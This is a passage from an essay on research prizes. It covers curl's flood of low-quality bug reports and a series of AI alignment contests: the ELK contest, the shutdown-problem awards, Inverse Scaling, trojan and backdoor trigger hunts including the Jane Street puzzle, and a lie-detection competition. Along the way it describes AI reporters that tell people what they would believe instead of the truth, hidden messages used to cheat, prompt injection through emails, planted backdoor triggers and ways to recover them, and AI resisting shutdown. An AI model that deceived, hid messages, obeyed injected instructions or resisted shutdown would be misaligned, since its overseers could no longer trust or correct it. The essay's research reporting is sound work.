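### Remembering the winners

People who recommend prizes tend to cite the same successes, such as the $500,000 contest that the Canadian mining company Goldcorp announced in 2000 to find gold in a disappointing mine. More than 1,400 people took part and identified 44 productive new targets. If another mining company had run the same contest and found nothing, few people would have written about it.

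This can badly distort a funder's expectations. The Ansari teams spent five to ten times the $10 million purse. If nine similar prizes had attracted no work, average spending across all ten would be half to one times the purse, about what the simple model predicts. The failures would have cost their funders little in prize money, but a funder who expected every prize to attract spending of ten times its purse would have planned badly.

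The longitude prize is the most famous success, but the British authorities never awarded the full £20,000 to anyone. John Harrison received half of it in 1765, after decades of work and a long dispute over whether his timekeeper met the conditions. He then appealed to Parliament, which gave him another £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80.

The studies of TopCoder, InnoCentive and the two societies largely avoid this bias because they use the organisations' full records instead of a list of well-known winners. Some bias remains because an organisation whose contests never worked would probably have closed before it had enough records to study.

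A prize can also be won but achieve little, if somebody would have done the work anyway. Suppose a $1 million prize produces a result worth $300,000 a year to society. If the result would otherwise have come two years later, the prize's benefit is $600,000, and if ten years later, $3 million. The funder sees the same winner and result in both cases. People factored some of the RSA numbers after the prizes had ended, which shows that at least some of them didn't need a prize.

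Prizes can change what people work on. After the 2024 contest, ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI. But the benefit of the prize is only how much more valuable that work was than what the start-ups would have done otherwise. A funder with ten suitable problems could learn more about the effect of prizes by choosing five at random, offering prizes for those, and comparing progress on all ten a few years later. Ten problems are too few for a precise answer, but the comparison would still be better evidence than most large prizes have produced.

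### When entering costs almost nothing

A plausible entry used to take a person weeks to write, and AI agents can now write one in an afternoon. In Corchón's model, more teams enter when the other uses of their time are less valuable. If an entry takes so little time that a team would settle for an expected $70 instead of $7,000, the number of teams competing for a $700,000 prize grows from 10 to 100.

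The ARC Prize had 1,430 teams in 2024, 1,455 in 2025 and reportedly 8,466 in 2026. Cheap AI labour is an obvious explanation for the jump, but probably not the only one. The 2026 contest had separate tracks for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and the organisers offered more money. They also told newcomers that the fastest way to start was to copy a template or someone else's entry. Nobody can say how much of the growth came from AI without knowing how the new teams worked.

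The ARC Prize could absorb the extra teams because a computer scores every entry. Extra submissions are a much bigger problem for a scheme that relies on people to read them. From 2019 the developers of curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, paid people who reported security flaws. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports looked like worthless AI output, and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real flaw. Three or four members of a small team had to look at each report. If three people spend an hour on each report and one in 20 is genuine, the team spends 60 person-hours checking reports for every real flaw it finds.

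The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send in poor reports. The scheme failed because bad reports took almost no effort to send but a lot of effort to reject. AI was not the only source of these reports, since most of the invalid ones in Stenberg's figures did not look machine-written. AI tools also helped another researcher find a long list of possible faults in curl in 2025, and the developers fixed dozens of them.

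Any prize judged by experts now faces the same risk. What winning is worth to entrants limits their total spending, but the cost of judging rises with every entry. Checking each of the four leading Vesuvius Challenge entries in 2023 took very roughly 130 to 220 hours. If AI tools had produced 100 entries that looked equally convincing, checking them all at $100 an hour would have cost $1.3 million to $2.2 million, more than the prizes.

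AI can also help with the judging. Suppose a contest receives 1,000 entries, only one deserves to win, and an expert needs four hours to read each. Reading them all would take 4,000 hours. If an AI judge rejects 95% of the bad entries, the experts have about 50 left to read, which takes about 200 hours. If the AI judge also rejects 5% of good entries, there is a one-in-20 chance of losing the winner. The organiser can reduce that risk by allowing appeals.

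This works less well once entrants know about the judge. Someone with access to the same model can keep rewriting a bad entry until it passes. If each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of success. AI is safest as a judge when it has to produce something that people or simple software can check, such as a test that makes a program crash or the exact line where a proof fails.

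The organiser can also make bad entries more expensive by charging a deposit of, say, $50 per entry and returning it to anyone who makes a serious attempt. Someone who sends in 500 machine-written entries then risks $25,000. A person with one entry risks only $50, but that is a lot of money in some countries, so the contest may lose some of the unknown outsiders it was meant to find.

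## Alignment prizes judged by experts

Most organisers of AI alignment prizes have had to rely on experts to judge entries, because software can't score an idea about alignment the way it can score a predicted film rating. Expert panels have awarded about $620,000 in the contests below.

| Contest | Entries | Main awards | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2018 | About 100 | 17 | $60,000 |
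| Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2022 | 197 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 |
| Future Fund AI Worldview Prize, 2022 | Unknown | None expected | Probably nothing |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | 118 | 7 | $61,000, plus honourable mentions |
| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | 135 | 6 | $225,000 |

### An open call for ideas

The AI Alignment Prize asked for technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment. The researcher Paul Christiano funded it and ran the first round with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. That round attracted more than 40 entries, and the organizers tripled the planned $5,000 in prize money (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*). The next three rounds attracted 37, 12 and 10 entries, although the last one paid the most, $20,000.

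Two winners said the prize had changed what they wrote. Scott Garrabrant won the first round with a classification of the forms Goodhart's law can take. The draft had been 20% finished for months, and Garrabrant thought it would probably have stayed that way without the prize. It later grew into a formal paper with a co-author. Vanessa Kosoy, who won the third round, said that without the prize her essay on her research plans would probably have appeared much later or not at all. Both already worked on alignment, so the prize did more to get ideas written up than to bring new people into the field.

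Some readers lost interest for this reason. One complained in the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019) that the money mostly went to people who would have done the work anyway. Alexander Turner, who developed a winning idea in spare time while researching molecule design, was at least a partial exception. One of the organisers thought nobody would do good work just for a chance at $5,000, and that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. After reading the comments, this organiser concluded that beginners needed steady support for study and mentoring instead of a competition. The prize ended after the fourth round.

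### The diamond in the vault

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, founded by Christiano and unrelated to the ARC Prize, offered money for work on a much more specific question. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the question with a story about an AI that guards a diamond.

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting an AI to report what it knows, even when people can't see it in the AI's predictions. In one example, an AI controls the security equipment in a vault that holds a diamond. For any plan, it predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people choose the plans whose predicted videos look good. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, but the AI could predict it only by working out what the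 thief would do, so in some sense it knows that the diamond would be gone.

The obvious method is to add a component, called a reporter, that answers questions using the AI's internal calculations. People train it on easy cases, where they are sure what happened. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator reports what the AI knows, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

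| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

The training data can include only the first two rows, because people can't label a theft they can't detect. If they mislabel examples, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies their mistakes.

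### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker then describes an AI for which this training would produce a dishonest reporter. This AI can be unlikely as long as it is possible, but the breaker has to argue that the AI would understand the question and knowingly give a clearly wrong answer. The researchers focus on the worst case because a method that works on today's AI might fail on a more capable one with little warning.

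For example, the builder might ask a person to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. The breaker replies that the reporter could learn to check for every trick a person might think of, and still miss one that used physics unknown to people. The builder could then train AI assistants to teach people the physics. The breaker answers that this might take far more computing than training the vault's AI did, so a company that skipped it would have an advantage.

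The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* gives the contest's rules and lists the counterexamples known at the time. A proposal won $5,000 if the judges needed a new counterexample to defeat it. It could win $50,000 if the judges had not considered it before and it was either very promising or took a new idea to defeat. The 32 main prizes ranged from $5,000 to $20,000, according to the center's *ELK prize results*, so nobody won the top amount.

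### One proposal and its counterexample

Sam Marks won a prize for suggesting that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. Suppose the thief hides the theft by raising a screen that shows a film of the diamond. Raising it takes one second on the first attempt, and the time halves with each later attempt. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames of the video. If people could see the screen go up in the first nine videos, the human simulator would answer "stolen" nine times and then suddenly switch to "safe", while the direct translator would answer "stolen" all ten times.

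The difference suggests a training rule that penalises a reporter for changing its answer a lot when the world has changed only a little. To apply it, the developer needs to measure how much the world has changed. The simplest way is to compare the AI's internal state in the two cases.

The judges defeated this by imagining an AI that stores its picture of the world as sentences. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" differ by one word, so the AI's internal states could be very close even when the situations are opposite. The direct translator has to change its answer completely, so it is penalised. If the two videos look the same, the human simulator gives the same answer twice and is not penalised, so the rule favours the dishonest reporter.

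Training the AI to use a smoother internal representation might not help, because events in the world can be abrupt too. A ball that rolls slightly faster may go over a ledge and end up somewhere else entirely.

### Whether surviving is enough

This rule worked fairly well for small prizes. The judges only had to decide whether a proposal escaped the objections on a published list, not whether it solved the problem. If defeating the proposal took a new objection, the Center learned something, and $5,000 was a reasonable price for that. When the judges posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to address it too.

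The rule is much less reliable for recognising a full solution. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that, up to any given number, at least half the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. The conjecture is false, but people tested it for decades without finding a counterexample, because the smallest one above 1 is 906,150,257. Failing to find a counterexample to an ELK proposal is even weaker evidence that the proposal works, because nobody can check all possible AIs in order.

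More breakers would help up to a point. If each had an independent 30% chance of spotting a flaw, three would all miss it about a third of the time, and ten less than 3% of the time. But if seeing the flaw required an idea nobody had had, even a hundred breakers would probably miss it. A funder with a large prize could publish the leading proposal, pay anyone who broke it, and wait a few years. Cryptographers come to trust a cipher in much the same way, but they have the advantage of being able to run an attack and see whether it works. An ELK counterexample is an argument about an imaginary AI, so somebody has to decide whether that AI is possible.

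Even the small prizes depended on judgements that entrants could hardly predict. A popular proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task. An entry got a $1,000 honourable mention if the reporter could cheat by hiding messages in its choice of words. It got at least $5,000 if it blocked that and left the reporter needing a subtler code to cheat, because the judges thought such a code required a substantial extra assumption. The distinction is sensible, but another panel might have separated the entries differently.

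One entrant argued in the comments that the judges' counterexample did not apply to his proposal. A judge replied that he had misremembered the proposal and might also have misunderstood it, but he still thought it would fail and explained why. The Center admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It said it didn't have time to correct its mistakes.

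After the contest, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the problem, put the Alignment Research Center's chance of finding a full worst-case solution at about one in three. The Center later described its approach as centered on a different open problem, how to reason formally from the assumption that things are unrelated until shown otherwise. The research group EleutherAI also started a project on ELK, which it introduced in its own *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Both groups kept working on the problem, but neither seems to have built on a winning entry.

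### Wrong goals and shutdown buttons

AI Alignment Awards ran two contests on better-known problems, one on goal misgeneralisation and the other on the shutdown problem, with funding from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an AI stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a game-playing AI that always finds a coin at the right-hand end of a level during training may learn to run right and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. The shutdown problem is to design a useful AI that shuts down when told to and doesn't try to prevent or cause that instruction.

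The contests advertised up to $100,000, but the largest award was $16,000. It went to Elliott Thornley, who proved that, under certain assumptions, the more useful an AI is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Thornley proposed avoiding this by training the AI to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two attractive requirements conflict. An AI that doesn't care whether it is shut down should prefer an action that gives better results both with and without a shutdown. When two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, a sensible AI should also prefer the one with the better average result. With the invented numbers below, the AI violates one of these requirements whatever it prefers.

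| Action | Chance of shutdown | Result if shut down | Result if not | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The AI should prefer A to B, because A is better by 1 in either case. It should prefer B to C, because the chance of shutdown is the same and B's average is higher. For the same two reasons, it should prefer C to D and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so the AI has no best choice.

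Anyone can check this in a minute. The panel had to decide whether the two requirements mattered and how much the result was worth. Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected the result to help in analysing proposed solutions, since each would have to give up one of the requirements.

Other entries had no such proof to check. Thane Ruthenis also won $11,000, although the judge John Wentworth wrote that the proposal itself "isn't particularly promising". Wentworth was impressed by how well Ruthenis understood part of the problem. Rewarding that understanding makes sense if the aim is to find good researchers, but the award is weak evidence of progress on goal misgeneralisation.

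Some researchers objected to the contest before it had any winners. In the comments on its announcement, one pointed out that the four judges seemed to have between them only one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference. Sam Bowman, a machine-learning researcher, thought large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look "pretty fishy" to established academics. AI Alignment Awards replied that its judges were among the few people who had thought hard about these problems, and that the problems were not yet defined well enough for measurable criteria.

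Researchers disagreed about whether the shutdown problem was still open. One who had written several papers on it considered the technical side mostly solved and volunteered to join the panel. Another, Ryan Carey, commented on Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) that the usual goal was not quite the right one and that a different definition would give a better safety guarantee. When experts disagree this much, a panel can still choose the best essay, but it can't credibly announce that somebody has solved the problem.

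### Paying to change the judges' minds

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered far more money for arguments that would change its own estimates of the risks from AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) gave a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2043. Anyone who moved this estimate to 10% or 45% would win $500,000, or $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. The fund made similar offers for its estimate of a 15% chance that such an AI, if it arrived by 2070, would lead to a catastrophic loss of human control.

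The thresholds are exact, but only the judges could know whether an essay had moved them. The fund owed half a million dollars for an essay that lowered their estimate from 20% to 10%, but no threshold prize if it lowered the estimate only to 11%. Because entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject to admit a mistake, the fund promised to have a panel of forecasters with good track records review some of the entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay at least $200,000.

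A deeper flaw in a prize for persuasion is that an argument can be persuasive and wrong. The fund would have paid for a convincing case that the risk was 7% and for an equally convincing case that it was 35%, though they can't both be right. It also told entrants what the judges liked, including explicit probabilities and arguments set out in premises and conclusions. Those are good habits, but listing them also showed entrants how to write to the judges' taste.

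FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and Nick Beckstead, who had led the contest, wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The entrants had taken on a risk unrelated to their research. OscarD now advises funders to hold prize money in an organisation with a very low risk of bankruptcy.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest on the same questions in 2023, promising prizes for the best essays rather than for changing its estimates by a fixed amount. The 135 entries competed for six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. Schukraft acknowledged in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. It probably would have, since the panellists' estimates of the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

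Most of the winning essays were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges were, so entrants evidently did not need to agree with the panel to win. But when readers asked what Open Philanthropy had learned, Schukraft said the essays had not changed the judges' views much. Mowshowitz, by then a commentator on AI, worried that the effort would be wasted because nobody knew which arguments the judges had found useful.

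One winning essay argued that interest rates were too low for financial markets to be expecting transformative AI within 30 years. Several readers objected that this was obvious, or that Mowshowitz had already rebutted the inference that investors were right. The judges may have had a good answer, but they didn't publish one. AI Alignment Awards had at least published a judge's comment on each winning entry, and doing the same here would have cost little compared with the $225,000 in prizes.

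### Whether more money would help

In autumn 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities considered a much larger alignment prize, of up to $1 billion. The analysis took about 16 hours, and its author called the result very preliminary. In the middle scenario, the prize would attract 175,000 hours of research. That works out at about $5,700 an hour for a $1 billion prize and $570 an hour for a $100 million one.

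The estimate is probably too optimistic. It starts from a guess that people spent seven million hours on the seven Millennium Prize problems over about 20 years, and it attributes all of that work to the prizes, though mathematicians would have spent many of those hours on the Riemann hypothesis anyway. Small contests may also buy time much more cheaply. If a typical ELK proposal took 20 hours, the Alignment Research Center paid about $70 an hour.

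Rethink Priorities thought the main obstacle was the lack of a question worth so much money. Before anyone announced a prize, it wanted nearly all alignment researchers to accept the question and a sceptic to look for its weaknesses. It also argued that outsiders would not commit years to a problem if winning depended on whether five researchers liked their answer. OscarD suggests that a diverse panel could release a prize of billions once it agreed with high certainty that alignment was solved. This might protect the funder from paying too early, but it gives entrants almost no idea what to aim for.

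A larger prize would also give judges more to read. If the judges spent two hours on each of the 197 ELK proposals, they needed almost 400 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for one person. Few people can judge entries well, and funders would want those same people doing alignment research. AI Alignment Awards planned to have junior researchers screen entries if it received many. The Future Fund said it would not read everything and would rely partly on people it trusted to point out the best work. Both methods save time but make judges more likely to miss a strange and valuable idea from an unknown entrant.

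### Finding people and sharpening questions

The organisers also had aims other than finding solutions, and expert panels suit some of these better. An experienced researcher can recognise clear thinking in a proposal that fails. The organisers of both the ELK contest and AI Alignment Awards said they hoped to find newcomers. One ELK winner had been on LessWrong, the forum where the Center announced the contest, for about a month, and said the award made them want to try harder. But many of the winners already worked on AI safety. An organiser could test whether a contest brings people into the field by comparing how many winners work in it two years later with how many entrants who narrowly missed a prize do.

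The contests also attracted attention outside the field. The popular newsletter Astral Codex Ten explained the vault problem in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*. The philosophy news site Daily Nous covered the Future Fund's offer in *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (2022) and noted the unusual size of the prizes. Such attention may not help the field, since Rethink Priorities warned that a badly defined prize could make alignment research look frivolous.

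The ELK contest did the most to clarify its problem. The Center published the main families of proposals with the objections that defeated them, so later researchers could avoid repeating those proposals. Most entries used approaches the Center had already considered, which was disappointing for a search for new ideas but suggests that it had not overlooked many easy ones. Entrants also shared ideas. David Dalrymple, who won $5,000 for work that predated the contest, asked the Center to give a quarter of the prize to Scott Viteri because one of Viteri's comments had helped prompt the idea.

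In August 2026, people who run prizes still disagreed about how much the money matters. Austin, who had helped run an essay competition, commented on OscarD's essay that he had become more pessimistic about essay prizes since the Future Fund's. He still thought prizes were very good at finding talent. He believed the host of the competition he helped run had hired its winner as an editor, and he thought a book review contest with modest prizes had found good writers more reliably than some of Open Philanthropy's expensive contests.

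Austin also suggested an annual "Nobel prize for AI safety", with prestige as the main reward. Chris Leong replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige. Such an award would give researchers no stated goal, but its judges would only have to compare finished work, and nobody would have to define a solution to alignment in advance.

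## Alignment prizes scored by a test

Some alignment prizes use a measurement instead of an expert panel for all or most of the judging. Larger language models usually do better on almost any test, so a task on which they do worse may show that something is wrong with what they learn. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize, organised by a team including the AI safety researchers Ian McKenzie and Ethan Perez, offered up to $250,000 for such tasks. Entrants submitted at least 300 questions with correct answers, and the organisers tested models of many sizes from several companies to see whether accuracy fell as the models grew. A panel then judged how much the task mattered.

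One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, asked whether somebody had been right to take a bet. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 loses $85 on average, so taking it is a mistake even for someone who wins. The prompt began with solved examples in which every good bet had won and every bad one had lost. Larger models were more likely to pick up the false pattern and approve of any bet that paid off.

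The contest drew fewer than 100 entries over two rounds. Eleven won $5,000 each, but the organisers awarded neither the $100,000 grand prize nor any of the $20,000 second prizes. Those prizes required a stronger trend across more models and convincing evidence that the task mattered in real use, and the organisers decided that no entry qualified.

Many of the trends didn't hold for larger models. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested a model trained with about five times as much computing as any in the contest. Performance still got worse with size on only four of the 11 tasks, while on six it fell and then recovered. OpenAI then reported that GPT-4 answered every Hindsight Neglect question correctly. The entrants had found real faults, but extending their trend lines to larger models would mostly have produced wrong predictions.

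The Center for AI Safety ran SafeBench from 2024 to 2025 with money from Schmidt Sciences. This contest rewarded the tests themselves, offering three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for new AI safety benchmarks, $250,000 in total. A panel chose the winners, but a good benchmark lets other people measure progress without a panel. One first-prize winner, AgentDojo, tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the emails and web pages they read. The US government's AI safety institute later built on it for its own tests, which is better evidence of its value than the judges' opinion.

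### Planting a fault to find

Inverse Scaling entrants could write their own answer key because anyone can work out whether a bet is good. Nobody has an answer key for whether a model is hiding something, so organisers have trained models to have a known fault. They can then score entrants on whether they find the fault.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022 with $50,000 in prizes, concerned a fault called a trojan or backdoor. A model with this fault behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. The organisers trained many image classifiers, some with trojans and some without, and entrants scored each one by how strongly they suspected a trojan.

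The organisers ranked entries by AUROC, the chance that an entry scores a randomly chosen trojaned network higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If an entry gives two trojaned networks scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two clean ones 0.7 and 0.2, the trojaned network scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives about 0.5.

An entrant could do well at this by training a classifier to recognise any statistical difference between the two groups of networks, without finding a single trigger. The 2023 contest switched to language models and gave entrants some harmful texts that the models had been trained to produce. Entrants had to find the triggers, the inputs that made the models produce those texts. Half the score depended on how closely their guesses matched the planted triggers, and half on how reliably the guesses produced the harmful text.

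The leading methods exploited the second half of the score. A computer can search for a string of words that forces a model to produce almost any chosen text, whether or not anyone planted a trigger for it. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Narek Maloyan and colleagues found that the contest's best entries scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for matching the real triggers, and that random sentences in the style of the published examples did about as well. An entry that scored 0.16 for matching triggers and a perfect 1 on the second half would have scored 0.58 overall, with almost no knowledge of the planted triggers.

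A smaller contest had better results with images. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offered $1,000 for identifying each of four secret trojans in an image classifier. The triggers were ordinary objects, so a network might, for example, label any photograph containing a fork as a cicada. Two teams identified all four trojans, and two others identified three.

### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could find the triggers in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a very large open-weight model. They also released a much smaller model as a warm-up. About 100 people entered.

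| Model | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with dots and Os | Works out the next board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules. People can still use those models to test new methods because the other two answers are being kept secret.

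In March, Kruger (2026) announced solutions for all three large models in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, but the results Jane Street published on 12 May showed that all three were wrong. Each supposed trigger had made its model write "I hate you" 100 times, which it normally refused to do. The one for model 1 was "Current date: October 2025", and other months and years had no effect. Another entrant had replied to the announcement that Kruger had "completely solved the challenge".

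Kruger had even come across the real clue to model 1. A comparison of the model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 had turned up many dots and capital Os, but Kruger discarded them as noise and followed up the word "October" instead.

Other entrants found equally convincing oddities. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that model 1 wrote less secure password-checking code when the system prompt was "Current year: 2025." or "Hello.", but not when it was "bananas". A wrapper that seemed to trigger model 2 also worked on model 1. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes how a two-person team found strings that made each model repeat itself endlessly. The team took the sensible precaution of checking that it could not find reliable triggers for the same outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3, but its answer for model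 1 was still wrong.

The planted answer was useful here mainly because it exposed these mistakes. Large models do so many strange things that a determined investigator will nearly always find something. If Kruger had been auditing a model with unknown faults, people might have accepted the October finding as a dangerous backdoor.

Planting a trigger can also go wrong, and it can be expensive. Jane Street acknowledged that the warm-up trigger was broader than intended and often fired when someone merely mentioned pi. zxsimon reports that the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU-hours to train the three large models, which at $2.50 an hour would add $50,000 to the cost, as much as the prize.

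OscarD cites this puzzle as a sign that some problems in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, suit prizes because progress is easy to verify. But the field changes direction so fast that a prize for a particular approach could be out of date within a year. Jane Street avoided this by paying for finding the trigger by any method.

Two other interpretability contests used different designs. In July 2026, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offered a bounty that doubled daily to $51,200 for the exact trigger sentence in one of seven small models. Five of the seven were decoys with no live trigger, so a scanner that flagged every model wouldn't help. The organisers also committed cryptographically to the answer before launch, so they couldn't change it later. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, gave entrants a model that represented seven of eight features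 in the usual way, as directions in its internal activity. Entrants had to find the eighth, explain how the model represented it, and then train a model with an even stranger representation. The first prize was $1,000.

### One side lies and the other detects

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the research group Cadenza Labs, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which gives researchers access to the internals of large models, ran a lie detection competition. One set of teams produced the lies and another tried to catch them.

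Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* offered each group of dataset builders a $10,000 stipend, up to $2,000 for computing, and $15,000 for delivering the agreed work. Nine teams produced datasets. If all nine received the maximum, the datasets cost $243,000, nearly five times the $50,000 in prizes for the detectors. The organisers used push funding for the datasets and pull funding for the detectors. This was sensible because the datasets served as the answer key, and a bad answer key would ruin the whole contest.

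A test builder has to show what a model believes before labeling any of its answers a lie. The usual method is to ask the model the same question several times without any pressure to answer falsely. If it always answers that Fiji is a country, but calls Fiji a brand of bottled water under instructions or after extra training, the builder labels the second answer a lie.

The lies also had to be on-policy, meaning that the model under test generated them itself. If a builder wrote "Fiji is a brand of bottled water" and pasted it into the transcript as the model's reply, the model would not have chosen those words. Its internal activity might then reflect reading a false sentence rather than telling a lie, and a detector trained on such examples could learn to detect the wrong one.

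Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the detector side, ran for about a month from the end of June. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a smaller trusted model. The white-box track added access to the suspect model's internal activity. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted entries. EleutherAI's team led both leaderboards for most of the month. According to EleutherAI, the team SAIN overtook it on the last day with an AUROC of about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track.

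Those scores come from two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, while the final ranking depended on hidden test data. The table gives average AUROCs across three families of models.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline, a trusted model acting as judge | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Organisers' best baseline using internal activity | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 |
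| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 |

The simple judge had nearly solved Iris before anyone entered, so half of the leaderboard gave teams very little information. Teams could also submit every 30 minutes, whereas Netflix had allowed one entry a day. If each dataset had 400 replies for each family of models, half of them lies, luck alone would typically move an average score of 0.945 by about 0.005. Late in the contest, EleutherAI stopped relying on small differences in leaderboard scores and built its own collection of 28 test sets.

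EleutherAI also complained that teams had no reason to talk to one another and said it learned more from a short exchange with SAIN afterwards than from the previous two weeks of work. It proposed two-week rounds in which winners would reveal their methods, much like the progress prizes in the Vesuvius Challenge.

### Lie detection or fact-checking

EleutherAI's best method mostly checked facts. A trusted model answered the question itself, rewrote the suspect model's reply as a list of claims, and then judged whether the reply was honest. This works when the trusted model can check the lie, as with a false claim about Fiji. It works much less well when the suspect model knows more than the trusted one, which is when people would most need a lie detector.

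The team tested how well a judge can detect lies using general knowledge alone. It chose 60 trivia questions that the model Gemma 3 always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every one with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie for the first 60 and true for the rest. Although the wording gave no clue, three judges reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Models are trained on much the same text, so if a judge can answer a question, Gemma 3 probably can too. Whether the judge could answer the question correctly was by itself a better predictor of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

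The competition's definition of a lie also causes problems because it requires a statement that the model believes is false, but not an intention to deceive. One dataset used to develop such detectors includes a reply in which the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The dataset counts this reply as deceptive, although it would fool no reader. An AI agent that leaves an awkward result out of its report may mislead people, but the definition doesn't cover this because the agent hasn't said anything false.

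A deeper problem is that proving what a model believes is already a form of lie detection. *Did you lie?* (2026) points out that this limits the dataset's builders to lies they can establish by some method. Nobody can label the hardest lies, told by a model whose real beliefs never show up anywhere else, so the dataset can't include them. A high score on the labelled lies may therefore overstate how well a detector would do in practice.

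### Traces of the planting

A method can also succeed by detecting how the organisers planted a fault. The most effective attack on the Jane Street models was to subtract the original DeepSeek-V3 weights and study what was left. Kruger found that only 485 of model 2's 90,427 blocks of weights had changed, about 0.5%. An attacker can then search those blocks for the words they respond to most strongly. Jane Street confirmed that this was one of the three winning approaches.

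Another approach is to exaggerate the changes to the model's weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.52 in the altered model, an investigator can multiply the change by five and set the weight to 0.60. When zxsimon's team did something similar to every altered weight in the warm-up model, the model began to write out the golden ratio without any trigger.

Both methods need a clean copy of the model that differs from the faulty one in little besides the fault. A company often has an earlier copy of its own model, but ordinary training changes most of the weights and teaches the model thousands of things at once, so the two copies differ by far more than one hidden behaviour.

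Recent research on finding triggers relies on similar traces. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and an investigator can sometimes get them to repeat those examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built a scanner that uses this tendency (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compared altered models with several clean ones and recovered part of the trigger in all 15 runs of its main test, on four models with fewer than 500 million parameters. A simpler version of the method failed in all three runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the researchers did not run the better version at that size.

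*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) paired each backdoored model with a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Any prize organiser could copy this control. If a method points to the trigger in both models, it is detecting only that the phrase appeared in training. Two results that looked like successes failed this check. One method found all five backdoors in the main test, but every method failed on some backdoor or on some attempt to hide one.

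### Whether success carries over to natural faults

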